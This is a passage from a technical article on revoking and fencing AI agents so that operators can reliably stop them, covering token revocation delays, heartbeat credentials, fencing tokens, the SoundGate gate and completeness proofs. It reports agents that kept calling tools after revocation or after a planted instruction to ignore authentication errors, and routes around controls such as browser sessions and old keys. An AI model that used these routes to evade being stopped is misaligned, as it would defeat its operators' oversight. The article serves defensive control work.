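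The people who manage access may not know about some of these credentials. Orchid reports that two-thirds of accounts belonging to software were set up inside individual applications, beyond the reach of standard identity tools. Orchid sells a product that finds such accounts, so it benefits from a high figure.

South points out that agents operating a web browser bypass the controls on programming interfaces altogether. A browser agent logged in to the payment service's website could issue a refund there without sending a request through the gateway. To stop it, the operator would have to end its login session or block the agent from reaching the website.

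The defence is to remove the alternatives before an incident by running the agent under an account that cannot read its owner's files or browser sessions, on a network that lets it reach the payment service only through the gateway. Ganesan's design also checks that the signing component launched the program requesting a signature. This check is weaker on systems that cannot reliably trace where a program came from, and the design does not protect against someone with full control of a developer's machine.

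At the payments company, the most obvious alternative credential is the old payments key, which the twelve agents still have after the gateway is installed. The company needs to rotate the key once more, give the new one only to the gateway and disable the old one. Any program that then fails because it was still using the old key has been bypassing the gateway, and the company can fix it before it needs to stop an agent.

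## How long a revoked credential keeps working

With a gateway in place, the operator can disable the refund agent by changing one record. The refunds stop only when that change has taken effect at every *checkpoint*, meaning any gateway or service that checks the agent's credential before allowing a call. A checkpoint using older information still accepts the revoked credential.

### Why revocation takes time

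The *issuer* is the system that creates credentials and records which ones are still valid. A *self-contained token* lists the agent's permissions and an expiry time and carries the issuer's digital signature, so a checkpoint can verify it without contacting the issuer. This check is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but it can't detect that the operator has revoked the token. Other tokens only refer to a record at the issuer, which the checkpoint has to look up on each call.

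Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) describe both designs in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, the internet standard on the subject. They point out that revoking a self-contained token immediately requires extra communication between the issuer and the checkpoint, which the standard does not define.

A checkpoint may also save the issuer's answer in a *cache* and reuse it to avoid a lookup on every call. Suppose the company's gateway keeps each answer for five minutes. If it last checked the refund agent's credential just before the operator revoked access, the agent can keep issuing refunds for almost five more minutes.

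Under OAuth, a program often holds a long-lived *refresh token* and uses it to get short-lived *access tokens* for its calls. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If an issuer can't revoke access tokens, the ones the agent already has keep working until they expire.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who revokes an agent's authority while one of its descendants is offline. A later descendant may then appear with a saved permission that still works.

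### How many calls get through

The number of calls that can get through after a revocation has a simple upper limit:

further calls ≤ *v* × Δ

After its credential is revoked, an agent can make up to *v*Δ more calls, where *v* is its call rate and Δ is the time from the revocation until the last checkpoint enforces it. With a five-minute cache, a refund agent that issues 60 refunds a minute could issue up to 60 × 5 = 300 more after the revocation.

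The actual number is often lower. Suppose the gateway runs on three machines that each handle 20 of the agent's refunds a minute, and their cached entries have one, three and five minutes left. The agent can then issue 20 + 60 + 100 = 180 more refunds. It would reach 300 if it sent all its requests through the machine whose entry expires last.

The formula starts at revocation, so this total excludes any refunds issued while the operator is noticing the fault and revoking the credential.

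Parakhin (2026) argues in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that companies designed their login systems around people and have neglected the call rate. If a revocation takes one minute to take effect, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 more, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000. A company can reduce the delay or the call rate. If the gateway limits the refund agent to 60 refunds a minute, the agent can't issue more than 60 during a one-minute delay, even if a fault makes it run faster.

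A single call can copy a customer database, so the number of calls does not measure harm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking access cannot recall information that has already reached a recipient.

### Five ways to limit the delay

The table compares five methods for the refund agent, using typical or published settings. The counts leave out refunds that the gateway had already forwarded.

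| Method | Most refunds after revocation | If the issuer or network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check every call with the issuer | About 1 | The checkpoint must either allow unchecked calls or refuse them all |
| Tokens that expire after 5 minutes | 300 | All agents stop as their tokens expire |
| Pushed notice that takes up to 15 minutes | 900 | A revoked agent continues until its token expires |
| Renewal signal every 10 seconds, valid for 30 | About 40 | All agents stop after about 40 seconds |
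| Credential that works 50 times | 50 | Each agent stops when it runs out of uses |

Checking the credential on every call gives the shortest delay between revoking it and stopping its use. The refund agent would need only one lookup a second, but the work increases when agents make calls faster or delegate tasks. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes tokens that each refer to their parent token. A service that checks the whole chain can enforce a revocation at any level, but each call takes longer as the chain grows.

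During an outage, a checkpoint that relies on lookups must either allow calls it can't check (*fail open*) or refuse them (*fail closed*). Failing open lets a revoked agent keep working until the outage ends, while failing closed also stops the eleven healthy agents. The company can choose separately for each action, for example by refusing refunds but still allowing balance checks.

With short expiry, the issuer only has to refuse the next renewal, so the checkpoint needs no lookup or message. The delay depends on the token's lifetime. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, gives a typical lifetime of one hour and warns that the service may take that long to react when an administrator deletes an account. The refund agent could issue 3,600 refunds in that time.

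Five-minute tokens cut this to 300, but the twelve agents then need at least 144 renewals an hour in total. The shorter lifetime also leaves less time to repair a broken issuer. A 20-minute outage would stop even healthy agents, which could have worked through it with an hour left on their tokens.

### Revocation notices

When the operator revokes access, the issuer can notify each checkpoint instead of waiting for the token to expire. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards, approved two standards for this. The Shared Signals Framework covers how systems send each other security events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers how they describe changes to a session. South recommends using Shared Signals to notify every connected organisation when a company permanently removes an agent's identity.

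Microsoft had already built a version for Entra, releasing a preview in 2020 and the full version in 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Entra describes how the issuer can signal a service to stop accepting a user's tokens, and how the service can report changes, such as a new network location, to the issuer. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

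Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that tokens under this system can also last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft reasons that a short lifetime matters less now that security events end access. Fewer renewals also make applications more stable. But if a notice never arrives, expiry is the only limit, and in 28 hours an agent calling at the refund agent's rate could make 100,800 calls.

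Continuous access evaluation covers less for software than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft's cloud services, and excludes the accounts that Azure manages on a program's behalf. An operator who disables an agent's identity therefore can't count on the other services the agent uses to reject its credentials quickly.

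A missing notice is hard to spot because a checkpoint that receives nothing may be cut off, or there may be nothing to send. A July draft from the OpenID Foundation (2026) requires senders to produce a test event whenever a receiver asks for one, so a checkpoint can regularly confirm that the connection works. The draft is meant to make different companies' products compatible, but it is unfinished. In September the working group agreed to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

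### Heartbeat-bound credentials

A credential can also depend on a signal that somebody has to keep sending. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes this for agents that create sub-agents:

1. The parent agent signs a short message, the *heartbeat*, every 10 seconds and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each call, along with its own signature.
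3. The checkpoint verifies both signatures and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age. It refuses the call if the heartbeat is too old.

To stop the sub-agents, the operator stops the parent's heartbeats. No message has to reach the sub-agents or the checkpoints, so this works even when the network has cut them off. The longest time a sub-agent can continue is

*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε

where *W*max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ*h* the interval between heartbeats and ε the difference between the clocks. With *W*max at 30 seconds and Δ*h* at 10, the limit is 40 seconds plus any clock difference. The extra interval appears because the checkpoint counts age in whole 10-second periods. A heartbeat from the start of one period therefore works until the end of the third period after it.

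Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds with these settings. With a two-second interval, the delay was 7.8 seconds, just under the 8-second limit. In a test with live agents, five GPT-4o mini workers kept making tool calls after Deochake killed their parent. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds Deochake observed, and could have continued for the rest of the hour. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the heartbeats helped only by shortening the delay, as the formula predicts.

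Deochake describes a 90-fold improvement, based on comparing 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token. The improvement would be 7.5-fold compared with a five-minute token. The checks added only 0.71% to the time the agents took on five sample tasks.

In another test, Deochake planted an instruction telling an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep working. The agent kept trying, but the checkpoint refused all ten of its calls. With only a filter on the agent's prompts and outputs, 20 calls succeeded after the revocation.

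A parent can stop one sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats, while the others keep running. But in Deochake's design, all of a parent's sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded one can keep running if another passes it a copy. Deochake suggests letting agents forward heartbeats to one another to make delivery more reliable. A company that wants to stop agents individually should give each one a separate heartbeat.

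Under this method, healthy agents also stop if their heartbeats fail to arrive for 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. Occasional losses have much less effect. In a simulated network that lost 10% of heartbeats, checkpoints wrongly refused 0.15% of calls, and sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced this to 0.01%. A parent can prepare heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection, but a revoked agent can use them too, so it may take longer to stop.

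Checkpoints need accurate clocks. When a checkpoint's clock ran 30 seconds slow, old heartbeats looked recent and a revoked agent could keep working for 70 seconds. A fast clock makes recent heartbeats look old and can lock out healthy agents. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can make new heartbeats indefinitely, so the company has to tell every checkpoint to reject that key. The payment service is unlikely to add a heartbeat check for one customer, so the payments company would have to put the check in its own gateway.

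### Limiting uses instead of time

With all of these methods, a faster agent does more damage in the same delay. Parakhin instead proposes credentials that work a fixed number of times, *n*. After *n* uses, the agent has to get a new credential from the issuer, which refuses if the operator has revoked the agent's access. An agent can therefore make at most *n* more calls after revocation, however fast it runs.

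Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls per time step, with these results:

| Method | Setting | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Periodic check | Every 23 steps, plus 1 step of delay | 2,400 |
| Pushed notice | 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| Use cap | 50 uses | 50 |

The simulated agent worked at a constant rate and nothing went wrong, so the numbers match the formulas exactly and confirm the arithmetic. The ranking depends on the chosen settings. In a slower simulation with ten agents and three levels of delegation, the pushed notice did best, allowing an average of 15 calls after revocation, compared with 32 for a cap of 60 uses.

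A cap on the number of uses needs an expiry time as well, because an agent that acts rarely can take days to reach the cap. An agent that issues ten refunds a day could keep using a 50-use credential for five days. The cap applies to each credential, so if three copies of the refund agent each hold one, they can issue 150 refunds in total. Something other than the agent has to count the uses, and if the gateway runs on several machines, they have to share the count.

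A lower cap on uses means more renewals. With a cap of 50, an agent must contact the issuer once every 50 calls, and with a cap of ten, once every ten calls. If the issuer fails, agents can finish their remaining uses, so a busy agent stops sooner than a quiet one. Parakhin also warns that a compromised agent could choose its last *n* calls to do as much damage as possible.

### When a revocation is complete

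An operator who revokes a token usually gets a success message, but this is weak evidence that the intended token has stopped working. Under the OAuth standard, the issuer also reports success when the submitted token was already invalid, so an operator who pastes the wrong text sees the same reply. Lodderstedt and colleagues also acknowledge that a revocation may reach some servers before others.

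Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender puts a notice in a queue.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver verifies the notice and saves it permanently.
5. Every gateway installs the block and returns a receipt.
6. No blocked effect takes place at any gateway during a set observation period.

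Under one definition, a revocation is complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has sent a receipt and no effect it should have blocked has taken place. Evidence from the first four stages, which end when the receiver saves the notice, can't establish this. Two revocations can have identical records up to that point, yet in one every gateway then blocks the agent, while in the other the message to one gateway is lost and the agent makes another payment. Anyone who sees only those records has to give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Telling them apart takes evidence from the gateways and from the effects themselves, or a guarantee, such as gateways that refuse calls when they can't confirm permission.

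Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this gap on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent revocation notices to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. In each round the researchers then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call that got through wrote a file or added a row to a database, and separate programs counted the files and rows.

With normal delivery, the gateways refused every call. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways and left everything else running. That receiver still acknowledged and saved each notice, but its gateways allowed 112 of the 225 calls, and all 112 took effect. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a fresh set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways again refused every call.

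The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four gateways they cut off, so the layout of the test fixed the figure of 112 in advance. The experiment shows what happens when this connection fails, but not how often it fails in practice.

The researchers also tested live agents running GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks from an existing benchmark. They revoked each agent's access after its first tool call, before returning the result. With normal delivery, the agents made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateway denied them all. With the last connection blocked, the agents made 344 more calls over 20 runs. The gateway allowed them all, and 145 changed a file or database.

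The figures of 31 and 344 differ partly because agents that received refusals soon gave up, while those whose calls succeeded kept working. The agents passed the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs, so the test is better evidence about attempted calls than about finished work.

Keycloak lets receivers collect revocation notices as well as having them pushed, but this second route does not necessarily recover a lost notice. Once a receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer offers it for collection. If the notice is lost after that, recovery has to start from a gateway's missing confirmation of receipt, or from a separate record of revocations that gateways can read directly.

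Liu, Yu and Zhang compared such a repair with other methods in a simulation of 1,000 gateways, a fifth of which did not receive their notices. With pushed notices alone, that fifth did not block the revoked credential. Adding a repair route limited unauthorised calls to about 0.9 per gateway and used eight messages per gateway. Regularly reading a shared log used six messages but allowed about 50 unauthorised calls, and checking every call with the issuer used 600 messages. When half the gateways missed their notices, the repair still kept unauthorised calls below two per gateway, but it exceeded the researchers' message limit. They simulated simplified versions of each method, so real products could perform differently.

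The payments company's operator should therefore keep a list of every gateway machine and wait for each one to confirm the revocation before announcing that the refund agent has lost access. If one of three machines does not respond, the operator can take it out of service, as long as the other two can handle its traffic. Otherwise the operator has to wait for that machine's cached permission to expire, and at 20 refunds a minute the agent could issue 100 more in that time.

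## Blocking a stopped agent's actions where they take effect

Once every gateway machine has confirmed the revocation, the refund agent can't send new requests through any of them. But if the agent left refunds in a queue, the workers that pay them may use their own credentials, which nobody has revoked. A *fence* blocks these refunds too, because it is a rule at a service, or at a gate in front of it, that rejects every later action belonging to a stopped run or agent, whichever program delivers it.

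### Numbering an agent's generations

A fence can use a counter. Each agent has a *generation number*, and each action carries the number that was current when the action began. The service stores the lowest number it accepts from that agent. To stop the agent, the operator raises this minimum by one, and the service rejects any action with a lower number.

Suppose the refund agent is in generation 7 and the operator raises the minimum to 8. The service now rejects refunds from all three copies, from the queue, and from any replacement that the supervisor starts in generation 7. The other eleven agents have their own counters, so nothing changes for them.

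The generation number also makes it safer to bring the agent back. The repaired agent starts in generation 8, and the service keeps rejecting any generation 7 calls that the harness is still retrying. A person has to release the new number, because a supervisor that released it automatically would let the faulty agent back in.

Something outside the agent must also attach the number, since an agent that could write its own could just write 8. In their paper on revocation for long-running agents, Zhu and Wang tie each number to a digital fingerprint of the grant behind it, so changing the number alone doesn't produce a valid permission.

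The generation number can also change when nobody wants to stop the agent. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes a trading agent whose order is approved in generation 41 and then waits in a queue. Before a worker submits it, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts generation 42. The earlier approval is now outdated, so in Shajari's design the check before the trade rejects the order, which then needs a complete new approval. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, and notes that the strength of the guarantee depends on how the receiving service commits actions.

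### Leases and fencing tokens

Engineers developed fences for ordinary programs that share data across several machines. A *lease*, which Cary Gray and David Cheriton described in 1989, is a lock with a time limit. It can give one program the exclusive right to change a file. If that program crashes, the lease expires and another program can take over.

A program may not notice that its lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, gives this example:

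1. Client 1 gets the lease with the number 33, then freezes while its language runtime clears memory.
2. The lease expires. Client 2 gets a new lease with the number 34 and writes to the file.
3. Client 1 resumes where it left off and sends its own write with the number 33.
4. The storage service has already processed a write numbered 34, so it rejects the one numbered 33.

The number is called a *fencing token*. Without it, client 1 would overwrite client 2's work, a bug the HBase database once had. Client 1 can't prevent this by checking its lease just before writing, because it could freeze between the check and the write. A request delayed by the network can cause the same problem. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

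The token protects the file only if the storage service checks it. Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between machines, offers a lock that issues fencing tokens, but the outside service still has to reject old tokens.

In Kleppmann's example, a new lease holder replaces the old one, and the storage service would still accept number 33 until client 2's write arrives with number 34. A stopped agent may have no successor to send a higher number, so the operator has to send the new minimum to the service and wait for confirmation. The service must also save that number permanently, or a restart could remove the fence.

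### The refund stop with a fence

Suppose the payment service supports generation numbers, and the operator raises the minimum while the four refunds from the earlier example are in flight. The agent's log still has the same entry for each, "Sent, no result", but the fence separates them:

| Refund | Position when the fence takes effect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paid, with the reply on its way back | The payment stands |
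| B | Lost on the network | Nothing |
| C | Accepted, with the payment still being processed | Processing continues, because the refund has passed its commit point |
| D | On its way to the payment service | The service rejects it on arrival |

The fence also makes the service's records easier to interpret. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that revoking access blocks a retry but leaves the outcome of the original request unresolved. Without a fence, an operator who can't find D in the records has to allow for D arriving late, which meant waiting two minutes in the earlier example. With the fence, the service can't accept D later, so the operator has to wait only the 30 seconds that new entries take to appear.

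After that, a refund that isn't on the list will never go through under generation 7. The operator doesn't need to know whether the network lost the request or only delayed it. If the customers for B and D are owed money, someone can issue new refunds in generation 8 without risking a duplicate from the old requests.

A fence at the company's own gateway can't stop D because the gateway has already forwarded it. The gateway checks the number before the payment service commits the refund, which leaves a gap like the one between checking a lease and writing to a file.

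*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes closing this gap by checking permission in the same indivisible step that commits the effect. In its tests, services with this check refused effects that had passed an earlier check but had since lost permission. When the agents got no signal that their permission had changed, all five models mostly went ahead with unauthorised effects.

An agent can still have useful work to do after a service refuses its request. In one set of tests, coding agents lost permission to publish a bug fix and were not told. In 11 of 12 cases, they published to a staging area they still had permission to use.

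### SoundGate's four rules

Few companies can add a fence to an outside payment service, but they can put a gate in front of their own tools. Khan, whose tests showed that frameworks let actions through after a cancellation or during an approval pause, built a gate called SoundGate to repair those failures. It runs as a separate program, and each tool must ask it before acting. The tool submits the run's identifier, an idempotency key for the action and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies four rules:

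- *Hold until decided.* It holds an action that needs approval until a person decides.
- *Cancel on rejection.* After a person rejects an action, it refuses that action even if the tool submits it again.
- *Remove duplicates.* It releases each action only once within a run.
- *Fence on cancel.* After the operator cancels a run, it refuses everything the run submits and drops any actions on hold.

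SoundGate checks the fence first, so a late approval can't release an action from a cancelled run. A hold affects only the action awaiting approval. If the refund agent is looking up an order while a refund is on hold, the lookup continues.

Khan also explains why a framework can't easily fix the approval problem by itself. If it runs several actions in parallel and one needs approval, it can make the others wait, let them take effect, or have a check outside the normal schedule decide on each one, as SoundGate does. A framework could include such a check, but a company that uses several frameworks would then depend on each one to add and maintain it.

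SoundGate's fence covers a single run, whereas a generation number can cover a whole agent. If the operator cancels the refund agent's current runs, the fence doesn't apply to a new run because that run has a new identifier, so the operator also has to prevent new runs from starting.

A second gap remains after SoundGate releases an action, because the tool's own code then makes the call. If the tool freezes before making the call, it can resume and pay the refund after the operator has cancelled the run, much like Kleppmann's client with an expired lease. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall an action it has released. To stop the agent completely, the company would have to wait for released calls to finish or also have a fence at the payment service.

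### What Khan proved about the gate

Khan checked SoundGate's decisions with four established tools. Some produce a mathematical proof, while others search every possible case within a limited range:

| Tool | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model of the gate handling one request at a time | All 11 items proved |
| TLC | Every order of events for small numbers of runs and actions | No violation in about 75 million states |
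| TLAPS | The same model with any number of runs and actions | All 68 proof steps verified |
| Loom | The actual program with two threads competing to use it | No failure in three tests |

The first three tools examined a model of the gate, so Khan also had to check that the program behaved the same way. The model and the program gave identical results on 12 million random operations. Khan also compared them on every possible state and operation for two runs with two actions each, and again found no difference.

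This work uncovered two faults that earlier tests had missed. One could release a held action twice, and the other could record a rejection for an action that the gate had already released. Khan fixed both, then introduced five other faults to check the tests, which detected all five.

The proofs cover the gate's decisions, but they don't show that every tool requests a decision or follows it. The gate also relies on components that haven't been proved correct, including the compiler, the operating system and the disk.

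### Results on six frameworks and the cost

Khan connected SoundGate to all six frameworks and reproduced failures from the earlier tests, three kinds each on LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft's framework, and two each on the others. SoundGate blocked all of them. The connecting code took 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript and required no changes to the frameworks. In a real company, finding every tool that needs this code would take much more work.

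The gate also worked when live models chose the actions. In tests with GPT-4o without SoundGate, an action took effect during the approval pause in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js. With SoundGate, no action took effect during the pause in 300 runs on each. In the earlier test with a refund instruction planted in a support ticket, the gate held all 121 refunds that had gone through without it. SoundGate doesn't detect planted instructions, so the person reviewing the refund still has to recognise that it is wrong.

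To check whether SoundGate disrupts legitimate work, Khan ran 20 simulated shop conversations with the gate and 20 without it, approving every change immediately. The gate released all 20 changes the agent submitted. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change and at most 3.3, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Eight of the 20 conversations had a different final outcome with the gate than without it, but the gated agent did better in three of those. Since the gate had refused nothing, Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. Twenty changes are too few to rule out rare mistakes.

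In a separate load test, the typical delay rose to between 7 and 11 milliseconds when SoundGate saved each decision to disk before replying. That delay would barely slow the refund agent, and saving the decisions lets the fence survive a crash. When Khan abruptly killed and restarted the gate, it still rejected duplicates and actions from cancelled runs.

If a tool can't reach the gate, it must not act, so a gate outage would stop all twelve agents. Khan tried a version with three copies of the gate on one machine. After the leading copy failed, another took over within two seconds and still refused an action that the first had already released.

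Khan designed the tests, the rules and the repair, and each rule addresses a failure that the tests measure. The results are therefore good evidence that SoundGate does what it was built to do, but weaker evidence about failures Khan didn't anticipate. Khan has published the gate as an installable package, so other people can try to break it.

### Proving that a withdrawn authorisation can cause nothing new

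An agent's work may spread across several services, each with its own queue and records. Zhu and Wang ask what evidence an operator needs before concluding that a withdrawn authorisation can't cause a new effect at any of them.

In their example of a queued message and a reservation, a remote worker can still complete a purchase, for instance, after the operator has cancelled the task, revoked its token and seen its process exit. Zhu and Wang's protocol deals with this case in four steps:

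1. *Make the cut.* The system permanently records that the authorisation's current generation has ended. Nobody can now issue credentials or delegate work under it. The same record fixes a list of the services involved and the messages already sent.
2. *Install the fences.* Each service learns of the cut and starts rejecting actions from the old generation.
3. *Account for the work.* The services report what happened to every job, credential, reservation and message that depended on the authorisation.
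4. *Give a verdict.* A separate program checks the reports and decides whether the authorisation can still cause an effect.

The cut doesn't take effect at every service immediately, so the outcome for the reservation depends on when the worker tries to confirm it:

| When the provider receives the confirmation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the cut | The purchase goes ahead |
| After the cut but before the provider's fence | The purchase goes ahead, and the provider must issue a receipt for it |
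| After the provider's fence | The provider rejects it |

If the first purchase is still unsettled at the cut, it needs a receipt too. The provider can issue these receipts only after its fence is in place, because each receipt records that the action came before the fence.

For a verdict of "stopped", every action *k* that a service *p* accepted under the old generation must satisfy

*k* ≺ *b*(*p*)

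where *b*(*p*) is the installation of that service's fence and ≺ means "came earlier in the service's own record". Each service compares events only within its own record, so the protocol doesn't need to match clocks or sequence numbers between companies.

Some of the work may also have a second valid authorisation, for example when the records agent works for both the refund agent and the billing agent. Zhu and Wang let such work continue only after a new check explicitly moves it to the second authorisation, without changing the operation. If the work needs both authorisations, withdrawing either one stops it.

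### Messages in transit and the three verdicts

Checking services separately can miss work moving between them. Suppose one service reports that its outgoing queue is empty and then sends a message. The receiving service reports that its incoming queue is empty just before the message arrives. Both reports are accurate when made, but the message could still cause an effect.

Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique identifier. It must have one record of being sent, from before the cut, and one record of how it ended. The receiver may have accepted it into a known job, a fence may have rejected it, or it may have expired under a deadline that the service enforces. The verdict can be "stopped" only if three sets of identifiers are the same:

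messages sent = messages listed at the cut = messages with a recorded ending

Matching totals wouldn't be enough, because the totals could agree even if one message went missing and another appeared unexpectedly.

The evidence then determines which of the three verdicts applies:

- *Not stopped.* There is evidence of an open job, a message in transit, or an action that a service accepted after its fence. This verdict applies even if other evidence is missing.
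- *Cannot tell.* Nothing shows that the work is continuing, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.
- *Stopped.* Every listed service has its fence, and the operator can account for all the work and messages.

Zhu and Wang prove that the "stopped" verdict is correct under nine assumptions, including a complete list of services, a working fence at each one and records that survive crashes. The proof covers only the withdrawn authorisation, so other work can continue and the original task may be unfinished.

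They also prove that if a service doesn't reveal its outstanding work and has no fence, the outside evidence can look the same whether or not an effect is still coming. The operator may then be left with "cannot tell" however long they wait.

### The 17 tests

Zhu and Wang built a version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases with outcomes specified in advance. All 17 matched. Seven of the cases, including the five runs described earlier, examined whether an effect could arrive late:

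| What the controller did | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and made the cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, made the cut and installed the fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Reloaded the saved records after installing the fence | 1 | Rejected |
| Used a process that had opened the records before the cut | 1 | Rejected |

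The first five cases isolate the fence's contribution well. In each, a separate worker process scheduled the same kind of effect before the controller intervened, acknowledged the cancellation, and then presented the effect anyway. The fence therefore accounts for the two rejections.

Of the other ten cases, two had missing evidence and ended in "cannot tell", and two had an open job or a message in transit and ended in "not stopped". In one case, the program correctly accounted for two actions that the service had accepted before its fence, and in another, work moved to a second authorisation. The last four tested how the program handled repeated requests and invalid records or permissions.

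A separately written checker reached the same results. Zhu and Wang also gave it 44 records they had altered to hide errors, and it rejected all of them.

This is a very small test. It used no network or outside service, and each effect was only an entry in a local record. The results show that the program follows its design in these cases, but not how often late effects happen, how long the protocol takes with real services, or whether a payment company would provide the evidence the protocol requires.

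### Services without a fence

Both SoundGate and the protocol by Zhu and Wang require *complete mediation*, meaning that every path to an effect must pass through the check. The most obvious difficulty is an outside service with no fence.

A payment service is unlikely to store generation numbers for one customer's agents, but a company may be able to get a similar result with ordinary keys. It can give each generation of the refund agent its own key and disable that key when it stops the agent. This works as a fence if the payment service checks the key when it commits the refund and if disabling the key takes effect immediately.

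Other services may give the operator even less control. Zhan and colleagues report that A2A, the protocol for assigning tasks between agents, gives the operator no fence, although the receiving agent can reject a task. An enforced deadline can help in such cases. If a provider reliably cancels any reservation that nobody confirms within 24 hours, Zhu and Wang's protocol can accept the expiry as evidence that the reservation is closed.

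When an action has several stages, the company must decide which stage to block. A card payment, for example, may first reserve the customer's money and collect it later. Khan notes that blocking the collection leaves the reservation in place. The customer then can't use the money until it is released.

### Paths that nobody listed

A "stopped" verdict covers only the services on Zhu and Wang's list. If the refund agent can also issue refunds through a browser login that nobody listed, the protocol can return "stopped" while refunds continue. SoundGate has the same weakness if a developer forgets to connect one tool.

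Khan offers a program that searches code for tools that bypass the gate, but it misses calls hidden in other companies' software and calls that the code constructs as it runs. A stronger approach is to confine the tools so that the operating system lets them connect only to the gate. Khan tested two ways of doing this on Linux, and both blocked connections that bypassed the gate. SoundGate also passed its tests with all five Python frameworks inside an isolated network.

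Even with the network blocked, a tool could write to a shared file, contact another program on the same machine or use shared memory. In Khan's test, all three routes worked until a further operating-system rule blocked them.

With this confinement, a forgotten tool fails the first time someone uses it, so the company can find the mistake before an incident. But a tool that can reach only the gate can't contact the payment service. The company's credential gateway would have to make the real call, which also lets it check the fence immediately before forwarding the call.

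Even when the list is complete, one gateway may lack the fence. Liu, Yu and Zhang's cloud tests showed that effects continued after a receiver had saved a revocation notice. They also examined eight prepared cases to see which evidence was enough to prove that a revocation was complete. Only one case was a completed revocation. Treating a saved notice as proof gave seven wrong verdicts, and requiring a receipt from every gateway still gave five. In those five, the observation period was still open, evidence about effects was missing, or a gateway had allowed an action despite issuing a receipt. The payments company should therefore collect the receipts and then check the payment service's records for any refund that it accepted after the fence.

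### Effects that came before the fence

The company still has to recover the money for refund A, and for C if it goes through. It can identify which refunds to pursue from the records from before the fence. If the cut takes effect at 10:00:00 and the payment service installs its fence 20 seconds later, the refund agent can add about 20 refunds to those the company has to pursue.

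## Stopping the spread of a faulty agent's output

The payment service now rejects everything from the refund agent's old generation, but other agents may already have read what the refund agent wrote. If they act on it, they use their own valid credentials and generation numbers, so the fence does not block their requests.

Suppose the refund agent also maintains a shared list of faulty products, and at 09:55 it wrongly adds a kettle. A support agent reads the list at 09:57 and starts giving vouchers to customers who bought the kettle. It is also about to tell a stock agent to order replacements. When the operator stops the refund agent at 10:00, the vouchers and the order can still go ahead. The support and stock agents work correctly and stay within their permissions.

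### How readily other agents adopt an error

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six multi-agent frameworks. They planted one plausible but outdated notice in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six, every agent did, even in some teams with a reviewer. Agents have good reason to trust their instructions, so an error in another agent's output may spread less easily.

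Repetition makes an error more convincing. In the researchers' model, if one colleague's message persuades an agent with probability *p*, then messages from *k* colleagues in the same round persuade it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For teams in which all agents message each other, the estimate of *p* is 0.37, so one colleague has a 37% chance of passing on the error and three together have a 75% chance. How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In LangGraph, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole team, while one that began with an outer agent reached about 10% of it.

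Other agents seldom repair the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response in any run fully removed the faulty information. The study used an AI model to annotate the runs, and it included only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents correct one another.

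### Tracing who read what

An operator who wants to hold only the affected work needs a record of what each agent read. In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) used such a record to repair a computer after a break-in. They undid the intruder's changes and reran the legitimate actions those changes had influenced.

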